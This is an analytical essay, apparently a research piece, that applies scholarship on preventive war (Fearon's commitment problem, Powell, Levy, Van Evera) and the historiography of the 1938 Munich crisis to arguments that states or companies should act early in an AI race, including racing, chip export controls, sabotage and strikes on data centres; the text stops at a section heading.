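# Lessons from preventive war scholarship for arguments to act early in AI races

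## Preventive war, the Munich crisis and the AI race

Preventive war is war that a state starts because it expects a rival to be stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack and may have no plan to. The attacker believes a war today would go better than the one it expects to face in five or ten years. This reasoning is at least as old as Thucydides, who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In the past few years, some writers, officials and company heads have reasoned the same way about artificial intelligence. They argue that a state or company must move first on advanced AI because a rival that gets ahead will be too strong to resist afterwards.

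Preemptive attack differs from preventive war. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack and wants to strike first. The standard example is Israel's opening attack in the 1967 war. In May of that year Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, sent away the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Historians still dispute whether Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, meant to attack, but the definition depends on what the attacker believes.

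Fourteen years later, on 7 June 1981, Israeli jets bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Israel did not expect an Iraqi attack that month or that year. Menachem Begin's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make a bomb some years on, and it wanted to strike before the reactor became radioactive. That makes the raid preventive. (Scholars disagree about whether it slowed Iraq down.)

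A government that attacks preemptively thinks war is coming anyway and is choosing who fires first, while one that attacks preventively is choosing a war that might never have come. Officials have a reason to blur the difference, since many international lawyers accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack, but most reject preventive war without UN Security Council approval. George W. Bush's administration presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive, and Israeli officials used the same word for their strikes on Iran in June 2025.

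Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written on the subject since the 1980s, prefers to treat prevention as a motive for war rather than a type of war. Wars usually have several causes. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly because the American oil embargo was draining its strength, and partly because it wanted an empire in South-East Asia. Calling that a preventive war assumes which cause mattered most and builds that cause into the name of the event to be explained. A motive can be weak or strong, it can work alongside other motives, and a government can have it for years without going to war. That makes it a more useful idea for AI, where most proposed moves fall well short of war.

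### The Munich crisis

Much of the modern argument about whether to fight sooner or later goes back to September 1938. Germany had annexed Austria that March. Adolf Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived and the army had built its main fortifications. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union had promised help if France acted first. Britain had no such treaty but could hardly have stayed out of a war between France and Germany. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times in September. On the third trip, at Munich on 29 and 30 September, Germany, Italy, Britain and France agreed, without Czechoslovakia's participation, that Germany would occupy the Sudetenland within ten days.

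Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. On 15 March 1939 German troops entered Prague and occupied the rest of the Czech lands. At the end of that month Britain promised to defend Poland. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later, eleven months after Munich.

Appeasement usually refers to Britain and France's policy in the 1930s of meeting German demands through negotiation to avoid war. Politicians have since used "Munich" as shorthand for the danger of waiting. Anthony Eden had the 1930s in mind during the Suez crisis of 1956, as did Harry Truman over Korea.

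If Britain and France had gone to war in September 1938, they would have been defending Czechoslovakia against an immediate German threat, which can be justified without any forecast about the balance of power. The war would therefore not have been purely preventive. But their leaders also faced the question that a preventive attacker faces. Germany and Britain were both rearming, so if war with Hitler was likely sooner or later, was 1938 a better or a worse year for it than 1939 or 1940? One school of historians holds that Chamberlain gave way in order to fight later with more fighters and radar stations. Others think that Germany made better use of the interval.

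Munich is also unusually good evidence. When a state launches a preventive war, nobody finds out what would have happened had it waited. Britain and France waited and war came anyway, so historians can compare the size of the forces in 1938, 1939 and 1940, though they still have to guess how a war in 1938 would have gone.

### What people say about AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it must match the most competent humans. They report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

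For arguments about acting early, the date of AGI matters less than what follows it. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build a better one, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might take months or a few years. This process is called an intelligence explosion. A country that went through one first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). The advantage depends on the gap between the two sides, so a country could have superintelligence without it if its rival also had superintelligence or could still hit it with nuclear missiles.

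Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the act-early argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which concludes that "the United States must win". He reasons that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would do decades of military research in a few years. His example of such a lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result, and that if the intelligence explosion is fast, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expects the leader to be able to find a rival's submarines and shoot down its missiles, so a nuclear arsenal would no longer protect the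 loser. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, while one two months ahead could not.

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members voted for, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people would call superintelligence. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters the strategic reason was that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological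 change can often shift the global balance of power.

In September 2026 President Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two days earlier Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had asked the industry to slow down. Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he thought would not happen (Duster 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

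Amodei called for a slower pace, but he shares part of Trump's premise. In the same essay, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. These questions also apply to Aschenbrenner's and Trump's arguments.

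That same month, Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, urged Chinese labs to build faster. According to *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026), his reason was that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs describe. An American who already believes in a race will probably hear this as a claim that a window is about to close, though Xu was not arguing that.

### Ways of moving early

Almost none of the people quoted so far advocate war. Acting early on AI can take at least four forms, and an argument that justifies the mildest may be far too weak to justify the harshest.

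A state or company can race ahead by spending more, building more data centres and taking fewer precautions. The commission's Manhattan Project is one such plan. Racing harms nobody directly, but Rendall and colleagues argue that it encourages both sides to cut corners on safety, which makes it more likely that people lose control of the technology altogether.

It can also deny the rival key inputs, above all advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and the commission asked for more staff to enforce export controls and for a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology. Racing and denial are easily combined. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

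Sabotage goes further, since it damages the rival's own programme, for instance through a cyberattack on a training run. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence based on this possibility, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises the theory as holding that any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance would meet "preventive sabotage by its rivals". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written in reply, treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint instead.

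The last form is armed attack, such as a missile strike on data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other about to gain a decisive advantage.

In the usual account of preventive war, a stronger state attacks one that is catching up, but in an AI race the state that is behind may have the stronger motive. If China believed that American AGI would soon leave it defenceless, it would see itself as the declining side, whatever its current strength, and would have a reason to strike. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, which does much research for the US government, compared both motives in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race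 for Advanced AI* (2025). They judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, and that a preventive attack was relatively more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to stop a rival from getting a monopoly.

### What an act-early argument has to assume

Whatever form the move takes, the case for making it rests on six premises.

1. Power will shift. The side that wants to act must have good reason to expect that it will fare worse against its rival as time passes. It must also expect the rival to use the extra strength. If a rival could bind itself not to, a deal would beat a fight; theorists call its inability to do so a commitment problem.

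2. Now is better than later. This does not follow from the first premise. A state may be losing ground over twenty years and still be better placed next year than today, because its own new weapons or chips are about to arrive. British ministers in 1938 were weighing exactly this.

3. The side that acts has judged its rival correctly, both what the rival can do and what it wants. Aschenbrenner advises Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues, two years later, do not think that China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence.

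4. The move will work. Bombs have to hit something the rival cannot easily do without, export controls have to keep the chips out, and extra spending has to turn into a real lead.

5. Others will not undo it. A rival can rebuild, retaliate, or copy what the leader has made. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American labs.

6. Nothing cheaper would do. Deterrence, better defences, inspection or an agreement might give most of the same protection. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail.

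All six premises have to be true together. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is still only 53 per cent. This estimate is crude and probably too low, because the premises are linked. For example, a government with good intelligence on its rival is more likely to be right about both the third and fourth premises. Somebody who thinks national survival is at stake may also be willing to act on worse odds. Waiting depends on premises too. Chamberlain's policy after Munich assumed, at least in public, that Hitler would stop at the Sudetenland, and that assumption proved false in less than six months.

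## Why the expectation of decline can lead to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that an expected shift in power does not by itself make war rational, and he tried to work out what else has to go wrong. For a long time, most scholars had looked no further than a government's apparent reason to fight before a rival overtakes it.

### The puzzle of costly wars

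War kills people and wrecks property, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war would end in. Fearon asks what stops them. In his example, two people have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each of them, which is $50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost. Because a fight would waste $40 in total, both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

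The same goes for states. Say that state A would win a war with probability p, that the prize is worth 1, and that war costs A and B the amounts a and b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists as long as war costs anything at all, even if one side is far stronger, because the weaker side can accept a smaller share. (He assumes that governments do not enjoy gambling with their survival, and that they can split the thing in dispute or pay each other for it.)

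A rational explanation of war therefore has to show why two governments miss a deal that both would prefer. Fearon finds two good explanations. The first is bluffing. Each government knows more about its own army and resolve than the other does, and each gains by exaggerating them. If both people splitting the $100 felt sure of winning, each would hold out for at least $80, and no split could satisfy them both. Fearon attributes preventive war to the second explanation, the commitment problem.

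### The promise a rising state cannot make

A rising rival does not want the leader to attack while the rival is still weak, so it has good reason to promise generous terms, both now and for decades to come. But once it is stronger, it can demand a better deal, and no court or police force can hold it to the old one. The leader can foresee this, so it puts little value on the promise and may prefer to fight while its odds are good.

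Expected decline can lead to war even if neither government is mistaken or malicious, and even if they agree exactly on how strong each is and will be and know each other's aims perfectly. In Fearon's account, the leading state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's, would have had a great deal of leverage over it. He reads 1914 in a similar way. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and a Russian pledge of restraint would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

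The leader also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rival would gain no leverage by growing, and the leader would have no need to fight now. But both sides know that once the rival has grown, the leader would be better off conceding than fighting.

Fearon puts this into a model. Each year the rival proposes a division of the prize, and the leader either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize for good. The rival would win with probability p₁ in the first year and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later year. The leader's cost of war is c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives next year compared with this one. The leader attacks in the first year if

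δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

After the shift, the rival will raise its demands until the leader is only just willing to accept them. The most the rival can offer in advance to make up for this is the entire prize in the first year. If that year, followed by poor terms forever, is worth less to the leader than a war today, no offer will prevent the war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a more general condition. M₁ is what the rival can secure by fighting, M₂ is what the leader can secure by fighting, and B is the value of everything they have to divide, now and in the future. Bargaining breaks down when

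δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where t is this year and t+1 is next year. The left side measures how much the rival gains in strength over the year. The right side is what would remain if each side received exactly what it could win by fighting, which is the amount that a war would waste. So a shift in power leads to war only if, within a single period, it is larger than the cost of the war to both sides together. A large shift that takes decades may never meet the condition.

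Powell applied the condition to crises in which striking first gives a big advantage. A side that waits gives that advantage to the other, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. He also showed that an indivisible prize does not solve Fearon's puzzle, because the two sides could avoid the fighting by drawing lots for the prize, with the same odds they would face in a war. The problem is again that the loser might not honour the result.

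If both sides care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for preventive war simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rival's chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, it must rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Two states that could ruin each other with nuclear weapons should therefore never fight a preventive war, provided they know this and expect the war to be total. But a shift of little more than 5 points would justify an attack that destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize and still settled the contest for good.

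*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to AI and treats commitment as the more dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, next year counts for 0.9 of this year, and war costs the leader 0.1 a year. The leader would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from next year its chance is only 0.3. (In Fearon's notation p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.7 and c is 1, because a loss of 0.1 a year for ever adds up to 1 at this rate of discounting.)

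With a weight of 0.9 on next year, this year makes up a tenth of the total value and later years make up the rest. War today is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year to the leader. After the shift it would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rival can push the leader down to 0.2 a year without provoking a war. At best, peace gives the leader the whole prize this year and 0.2 a year from then on, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. That is less than the 0.5 from war, so the leader fights. Fearon's formula gives the same answer, because 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23 exceeds the right-hand side of 0.01.

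If war also costs the rival 0.1 a year, the rival expects 0.3 from fighting now, and both sides would do better with a permanent 60–40 split in the leader's favour than with war. But from next year the rival could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it would not keep accepting 0.4.

A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the leader's chance next year is 0.55, peace is worth up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, which is just enough to prevent war. The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the leader's chance falls by 0.05 a year for six years, it still ends up at 0.3, the position that the leader in the original example went to war to avoid. But this leader never fights, because in each of those years, one more year of good terms is worth slightly more than a war.

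The large shift may be only a possibility. Let q be the probability that the leader's chance falls to 0.3, with the chance otherwise staying at 0.6. Peace is then worth at most 0.55 − 0.27q, and the leader does better by going to war once q is above about 0.19. A leader that attacks when q is 0.2 will, four times out of five, have attacked a rival that was not going to overtake it.

War may only delay the shift in power. If the leader gets 0.5 a year until the rival recovers and 0.2 a year afterwards, the war has to delay the shift by about three years for the leader to do better than the 0.28 it would get in peace. This assumes the war stops reducing the leader's payoff when the rival recovers. If the war reduces it by 0.1 a year forever, as in Fearon's model, the delay has to last six years.

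These thresholds depend heavily on what we assume about bargaining. In Fearon's model the rival makes every demand, so the leader never gets more than it could by fighting. Powell's condition gives the leader the best terms that the rival would still honour. After the shift the rival can get 0.6 by fighting, so the leader could keep as much as 0.4, and peace is worth up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 to the leader. Fighting is still slightly better for the leader, but the other thresholds change a lot.

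| War pays for the leader if | Rival squeezes the leader to the limit | Leader gets the best terms the rival would honour |
|---|---|---|
| its chance of winning next year is certain to be below | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| the probability of a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is above | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| the war puts that fall off by at least | 3 years | 9 years |

If a large, fast shift in power is certain, the leader fights under either assumption about how hard the rival would bargain. If the shift is uncertain, or war would only delay it, the leader's choice depends on which assumption is right.

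Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study leaders who cannot tell whether a rival is arming. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, such as a weapons programme, rather than economic growth. If the leader can see every investment, peace holds, because the rival knows that the leader would attack before the weapons were ready. If the rival can hide its work, it may be tempted to present the finished weapons as a fait accompli, and the leader may then attack on suspicion. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming. They use the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

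In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake identifies the lag between investment and military strength as the key to their model, because it gives the leading state a window for attack. His own explanation of the Iraq war gives more weight to biased thinking in Washington and Baghdad, which a model of two rational states cannot capture.

### When decline makes war more likely

Fearon and Powell reduce the problem to a few numbers, but Jack Levy had earlier listed more of the factors that governments weigh. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), he proposed that the motive for preventive war grows with the speed of a state's military decline, how inferior it expects to become, the likelihood of a later war, and the chance of winning now with acceptable losses. He also included the leaders' attitude to risk, the influence of the armed forces, and the government's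 security at home.

Levy's 2011 restatement, *Preventive War*, explains further why the speed of a rival's rise matters. Leaders rarely know how far a rival will rise, so they use the pace as a clue. A fast rise also leaves less time to rearm, find allies or come to terms. A rival can alarm the leading state without overtaking it. Crossing a threshold may be enough, and the clearest case is getting a nuclear weapon.

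Leaders have less reason to fight over a loss of relative power if they expect to reverse it. The central argument of Norrin Ripsman and Levy's 2007 article on the 1930s is that British leaders put off a confrontation with Germany because they expected its lead to be temporary. But if Britain was going to catch up, Germany faced decline and had a reason to fight first. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would fall after 1943–45, as other countries rearmed.

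Levy argues that it also matters how a leader expects the rival to use its strength. An old quarrel or a disputed border makes it easier to believe that the rival will use its power to the full. Some leaders become fatalistic, as Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, did in 1912 when he said that he thought war unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Levy suspects that statesmen who call a war inevitable usually mean that it is very likely, which is a large difference for anyone deciding whether to start one.

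A better chance of winning now strengthens the motive for preventive war, which is why weak states seldom start one, with Japan in 1941 a notable exception. But a state with an overwhelming lead has little to fear from a rival that is growing from a very low base, so it may not attack. Allies can make a preventive war winnable, but a declining state that expects to have allies later can wait more safely.

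Levy draws on psychology experiments showing that people often gamble to avoid a loss when they would refuse the same gamble for a gain. A government watching its position slip may therefore take chances that a cold calculation would rule out. In the example, if the leader gets the best terms the rival would honour, peace is worth 0.46 to it and war is worth 0.5. A modest dislike of risk would be enough to keep the peace, and a taste for risk would push the leader further towards war.

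Domestic politics mostly affects how much leaders care about the future. An elected politician faces the consequences of a war immediately but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. If the leader in the example gave next year only half the weight of this one, peace would be worth up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and it would not fight. Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies do not wage preventive war on states of similar strength. Levy thinks this claim is too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant to do so. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war if victory would help it stay in office, even when the country as a whole would be better off with a deal.

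Levy offers all of this as hypotheses and calls for more testing. In 2011 he still knew of no war that the preventive motive alone would have caused.

### Windows of opportunity

In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera distinguishes a window of opportunity, which is a fading chance to attack successfully, from a window of vulnerability, which is a growing danger of being attacked successfully. Van Evera argues that war is more likely when the balance of power swings sharply. The declining side may attack, but it also has to hurry its diplomacy, and it gains little from an agreement that the rising side will soon be strong enough to break. Fearon credits Van Evera's 1984 doctoral thesis as the one earlier work to discuss this at length. A larger theme of the book is that leaders often misread the balance, and that imagined windows have been more dangerous than real ones.

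Richard Ned Lebow asked in 1984 whether states attack when the military balance favours them, and found that they often do not. Levy objects that Lebow looked mainly at times when the balance was favourable, not at states that feared losing their advantage. A state that is strong today and expects to be strong in ten years has no reason to hurry, so we can learn little about preventive war from its restraint.

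Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars are typically started by dominant military powers that fear deep and unavoidable decline. He thinks the most dangerous state is one that leads in military strength but trails in economic output, population and territory, because it expects its rival's army to grow to match the rival's resources. His model case is Germany facing Russia before 1914. Copeland also thinks the number of great powers matters. If there are several, a declining state needs a large military lead before it will risk war, because the war could weaken it and leave it to face the others. If there are only two, it has less to fear from bystanders and fewer potential allies to wait for, so it might attack even if it is merely equal to its rival.

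The political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argue that war comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state and fights to change the rules. Their theory of power transitions leaves open why the challenger would fight then, when it could wait a few years and win more easily. Copeland does not face this question because he argues that the declining state starts the war.

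### Objections to fighting early

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, is supposed to have said that preventive war is like suicide for fear of death. In his 1888 *Speech to Reichstag on Diplomacy*, he did ask for a stronger army and argue against attacking first, because the attacker would lose the moral advantage. The remark about suicide came back into use around the invasion of Iraq. Betts uses the same idea in *Striking First* (2003) to argue against preventive war, because leaders can seldom know that the war they fear would ever come, and starting a war makes it certain.

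The objection is strong against people who say that war is coming anyway. It is weaker against Fearon, whose leader fights to avoid bad terms and does not need to expect an attack. But his model has a similar problem. The leader in the example accepts a 40 per cent chance of losing everything to escape a peace in which it would have kept at least a fifth of the prize. Few governments would call that prudent if the prize were the country itself.

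Powell describes a second route to war, in which a state finds that paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, in which he worried about the burden of staying ready to answer a Soviet nuclear attack at any moment, but the United States kept paying for deterrence.

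The case for war is weaker still when the decline is years away. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's chance of winning will stay at 0.6 for five years and then drop to 0.3. The leader can fight in the fifth year at today's odds, so it has no need to fight in the first. A year of peace followed by the option of war is worth up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, against 0.5 for war now. Even if the rival conceded only half the prize this year, the leader would lose nothing by waiting. In the meantime the rival might stumble, change its government or agree to limits. However, the leader needs to be able to recognise the last year before its odds fall, and a government that doubts its intelligence reports may feel pushed to act sooner.

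Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory explains how fighting starts but not how it solves the problem. In Fearon's model, war ends the contest for good because the winner takes everything. Most real wars end in a negotiated peace between two states that still exist, and one of them may still be rising. If they could not trust each other before the war, it is unclear why they can afterwards. Leventoğlu and Slantchev answer that fighting destroys so much that continuing the war loses its appeal, and by then both sides may be worse off than if they had conceded at the start.

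Finally, the two sides can bargain over the source of power itself. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, since that can save it from an attack. He interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. If the rival in the example could reliably stop growing when its chance of winning reached 0.45, the leader would have no reason to attack, and the rival would get about 0.5 a year instead of 0.3 from war.

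Bargaining of this kind gets harder when a single concession can shift power sharply. Powell discusses disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. If each small concession makes the other side only slightly stronger, a state can keep conceding without ever preferring to fight. But if one concession includes a mountain pass or a line of forts, the balance of power may shift suddenly, and a state that was willing to make many other concessions may refuse to make that one. The leader must also be able to check that the rival has kept to the limit, because Debs and Monteiro's model implies that a secret programme would undo the agreement.

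## How historians have judged Britain's decision in 1938

The Sudetenland, with its mountains and forts, was a concession of this kind, and Britain and France immediately strengthened Germany by agreeing to hand it over. Historians have argued ever since about why Chamberlain's government made this decision and whether it had a better choice. For twenty years nearly all of them condemned the decision. In the 1960s many began to defend it, but by the end of the 1990s most were critical again. New documents explain only some of these changes in opinion.

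### The case against Chamberlain

The most influential early attack on appeasement came out in July 1940, just after Dunkirk, when Britain expected a German invasion. Three journalists, one of them the future Labour leader Michael Foot, wrote *Guilty Men* in a few days under the name "Cato". They accused Chamberlain, his predecessor Stanley Baldwin and their circle of trusting Hitler and neglecting Britain's defences. They had no access to government papers and wanted to drive the remaining appeasers out of office. Finney (2000), in *The Romance of Decline*, points out that "Cato" took British strength for granted, which left only folly or cowardice to explain why Britain had not stopped Hitler.

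Chamberlain's family asked Keith Feiling, an Oxford historian, to write his biography from his diary and letters. *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* (Peden, 2023) describes how Feiling's book, published in 1946, set out Chamberlain's hatred of war and his belief that nobody could ask Britons to die to stop German speakers from leaving Czechoslovakia. The biography made little impression because two years later Churchill published *The Gathering Storm*, the first volume of his history of the war.

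Churchill called the Second World War "the unnecessary war" and claimed that Britain, France and the Soviet Union together could easily have stopped Hitler in 1938. Instead Britain went to war a year later over Poland, without a Soviet alliance and against a Germany that had taken over Czechoslovakia's resources. Churchill had been one of Chamberlain's chief critics, so he was not a neutral witness. David Reynolds, who studied how Churchill wrote his war memoirs, found that omissions and careful wording made the missed chances look better than they were. Churchill also wrote comparatively little about Japan and Italy, which later became central to defences of Chamberlain.

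### The revisionists

A. J. P. Taylor broke the consensus in 1961 with *The Origins of the Second World War*. He denied that Hitler had a plan for war and called Munich "a triumph for all that was best and most enlightened in British life". Readers still disagree about whether he meant this as praise or sarcasm. In Taylor's view, Chamberlain acted out of concern for the rights of the Sudeten Germans, not because Britain was militarily weak. That is almost the opposite of the buying-time thesis, and Finney thinks it takes some ingenuity to read Taylor as a defender of Chamberlain.

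In 1965 the historian Donald Cameron Watt predicted that a revisionist school would emerge and explain appeasement by the limits on British power. He thought such accounts would seem plausible to people who were living through the end of that power. Keith Robbins and W. N. Medlicott published books along these lines in 1968, before historians had worked through the government's files. Medlicott already argued that Chamberlain wanted diplomacy to gain time until Britain finished its defence preparations in 1939.

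The Public Records Act of 1967 cut the time government papers stayed closed from fifty years to thirty. Historians could now read what the Cabinet, the Treasury and the defence departments had said to each other, and from 1975 they could also read Chamberlain's own papers. The files confirmed that ministers had worried constantly about Britain's limits, and revisionists used the files to build a detailed case.

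Ministers worried first about what rearmament would do to the economy. They thought that too much borrowing would cause inflation, that heavy taxation would bring back the Depression, and that arms orders would pull factories away from exports while adding to imports of raw materials. Skilled workers were also scarce. The Treasury considered a sound economy part of Britain's defences, since Britain expected to win a long war by outlasting Germany. Peden notes that even John Maynard Keynes, who is often quoted against the Treasury on such questions, thought in 1937 that borrowing for rearmament might be inflationary.

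Britain also had to defend itself against Germany in Europe, Italy in the Mediterranean and Japan in East Asia at the same time. It could not count on anyone's help. The United States was staying out, few British ministers trusted Stalin, and France had sixteen coalition governments between 1932 and 1940. The Dominions, self-governing countries such as Canada and South Africa, did not want to fight over Czechoslovakia. Many British voters remembered the First World War and did not want another.

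Fear of bombing made all this worse. Planners in the late 1930s thought a German air offensive might kill 600,000 people in sixty days. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the army, navy and air force, were pessimistic throughout. In November 1937 they told ministers they could not foresee a time when Britain would be able to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time. In March 1938 they advised that nothing Britain and its possible allies did could keep the German army out of Bohemia.

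Revisionists disagreed about what followed from these constraints. David Dilks portrayed Chamberlain as a shrewd statesman who used the delay to prepare for a war he hoped to avoid, and who brought a united country into it at the best available moment. John Charmley, in *Chamberlain and the Lost Peace* (1989), argued that appeasement offered the only hope of avoiding war and saving the empire, and that Britain should not have abandoned it after Hitler took Prague.

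### Parker's reply

Critics of the revisionist case had argued all along that some of the constraints were excuses, and that Chamberlain ignored them when it suited him. He told the Cabinet that the Dominions would not fight for Czechoslovakia, but six months later he guaranteed Poland without consulting them. The public was not simply pacifist, and the government had worked hard to keep criticism of its policy out of the newspapers. During the September crisis the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, telegraphed Chamberlain that most people seemed to feel Britain had "gone to the limit of concession". Langworth quotes this message in *Munich Reflections* as evidence against the idea that the country would not fight.

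Conscription is another example. On 28 March 1939 Sir Horace Wilson, Chamberlain's closest adviser, told the war minister that it was out of the question because the trade unions would oppose it. The government announced it four weeks later. So the limits could move, but they might not have moved in 1938, before Hitler's seizure of Prague changed many minds.

Alastair Parker, an Oxford historian, collected the objections to the revisionist case in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993). He accepted much of that case, agreeing that Britain's position was difficult, that Chamberlain was neither a coward nor a fool, and that he had not recklessly neglected rearmament. But Parker argued that Chamberlain had real choices and repeatedly chose conciliation because he thought it was right. Chamberlain believed that Hitler was rational and might be satisfied, so he held back from faster rearmament and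 from a close alliance with France around which other states, including the Soviet Union, could have gathered. Parker thought this probably stifled a serious chance of preventing the war.

That claim depends on what Hitler would have done when faced with such an alliance, which historians cannot learn from British archives. Andrew Stedman later examined the main alternatives, including alliances, faster rearmament and collective action through the League of Nations, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler. Charmley argued that Churchill's version of the alliance might have tempted Germany to strike during the talks, and that building aircraft as fast as Churchill wanted would have filled the air force with planes that were obsolete by 1940. Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, was sure that Britain could have had a Soviet alliance in the summer of 1939 if Chamberlain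 had been less hostile to communism. Keith Neilson replied that Britain had good reasons to distrust Soviet offers.

Parker and the revisionists had read largely the same papers. Finney takes this as evidence that shifts in Britain's idea of itself and in academic fashion changed historians' minds more than the archives did. He has a point, since Watt described the revisionist school before the records were open. But the records do refute the claim by "Cato" that ministers gave little thought to Britain's defences. They can't show what would have happened had Britain acted differently, and Peden traces many of the remaining disagreements to rival assumptions about this. In his own book, he examines whether Churchill's proposals were practical as well as whether Chamberlain's worked.

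### Whether Chamberlain meant to buy time

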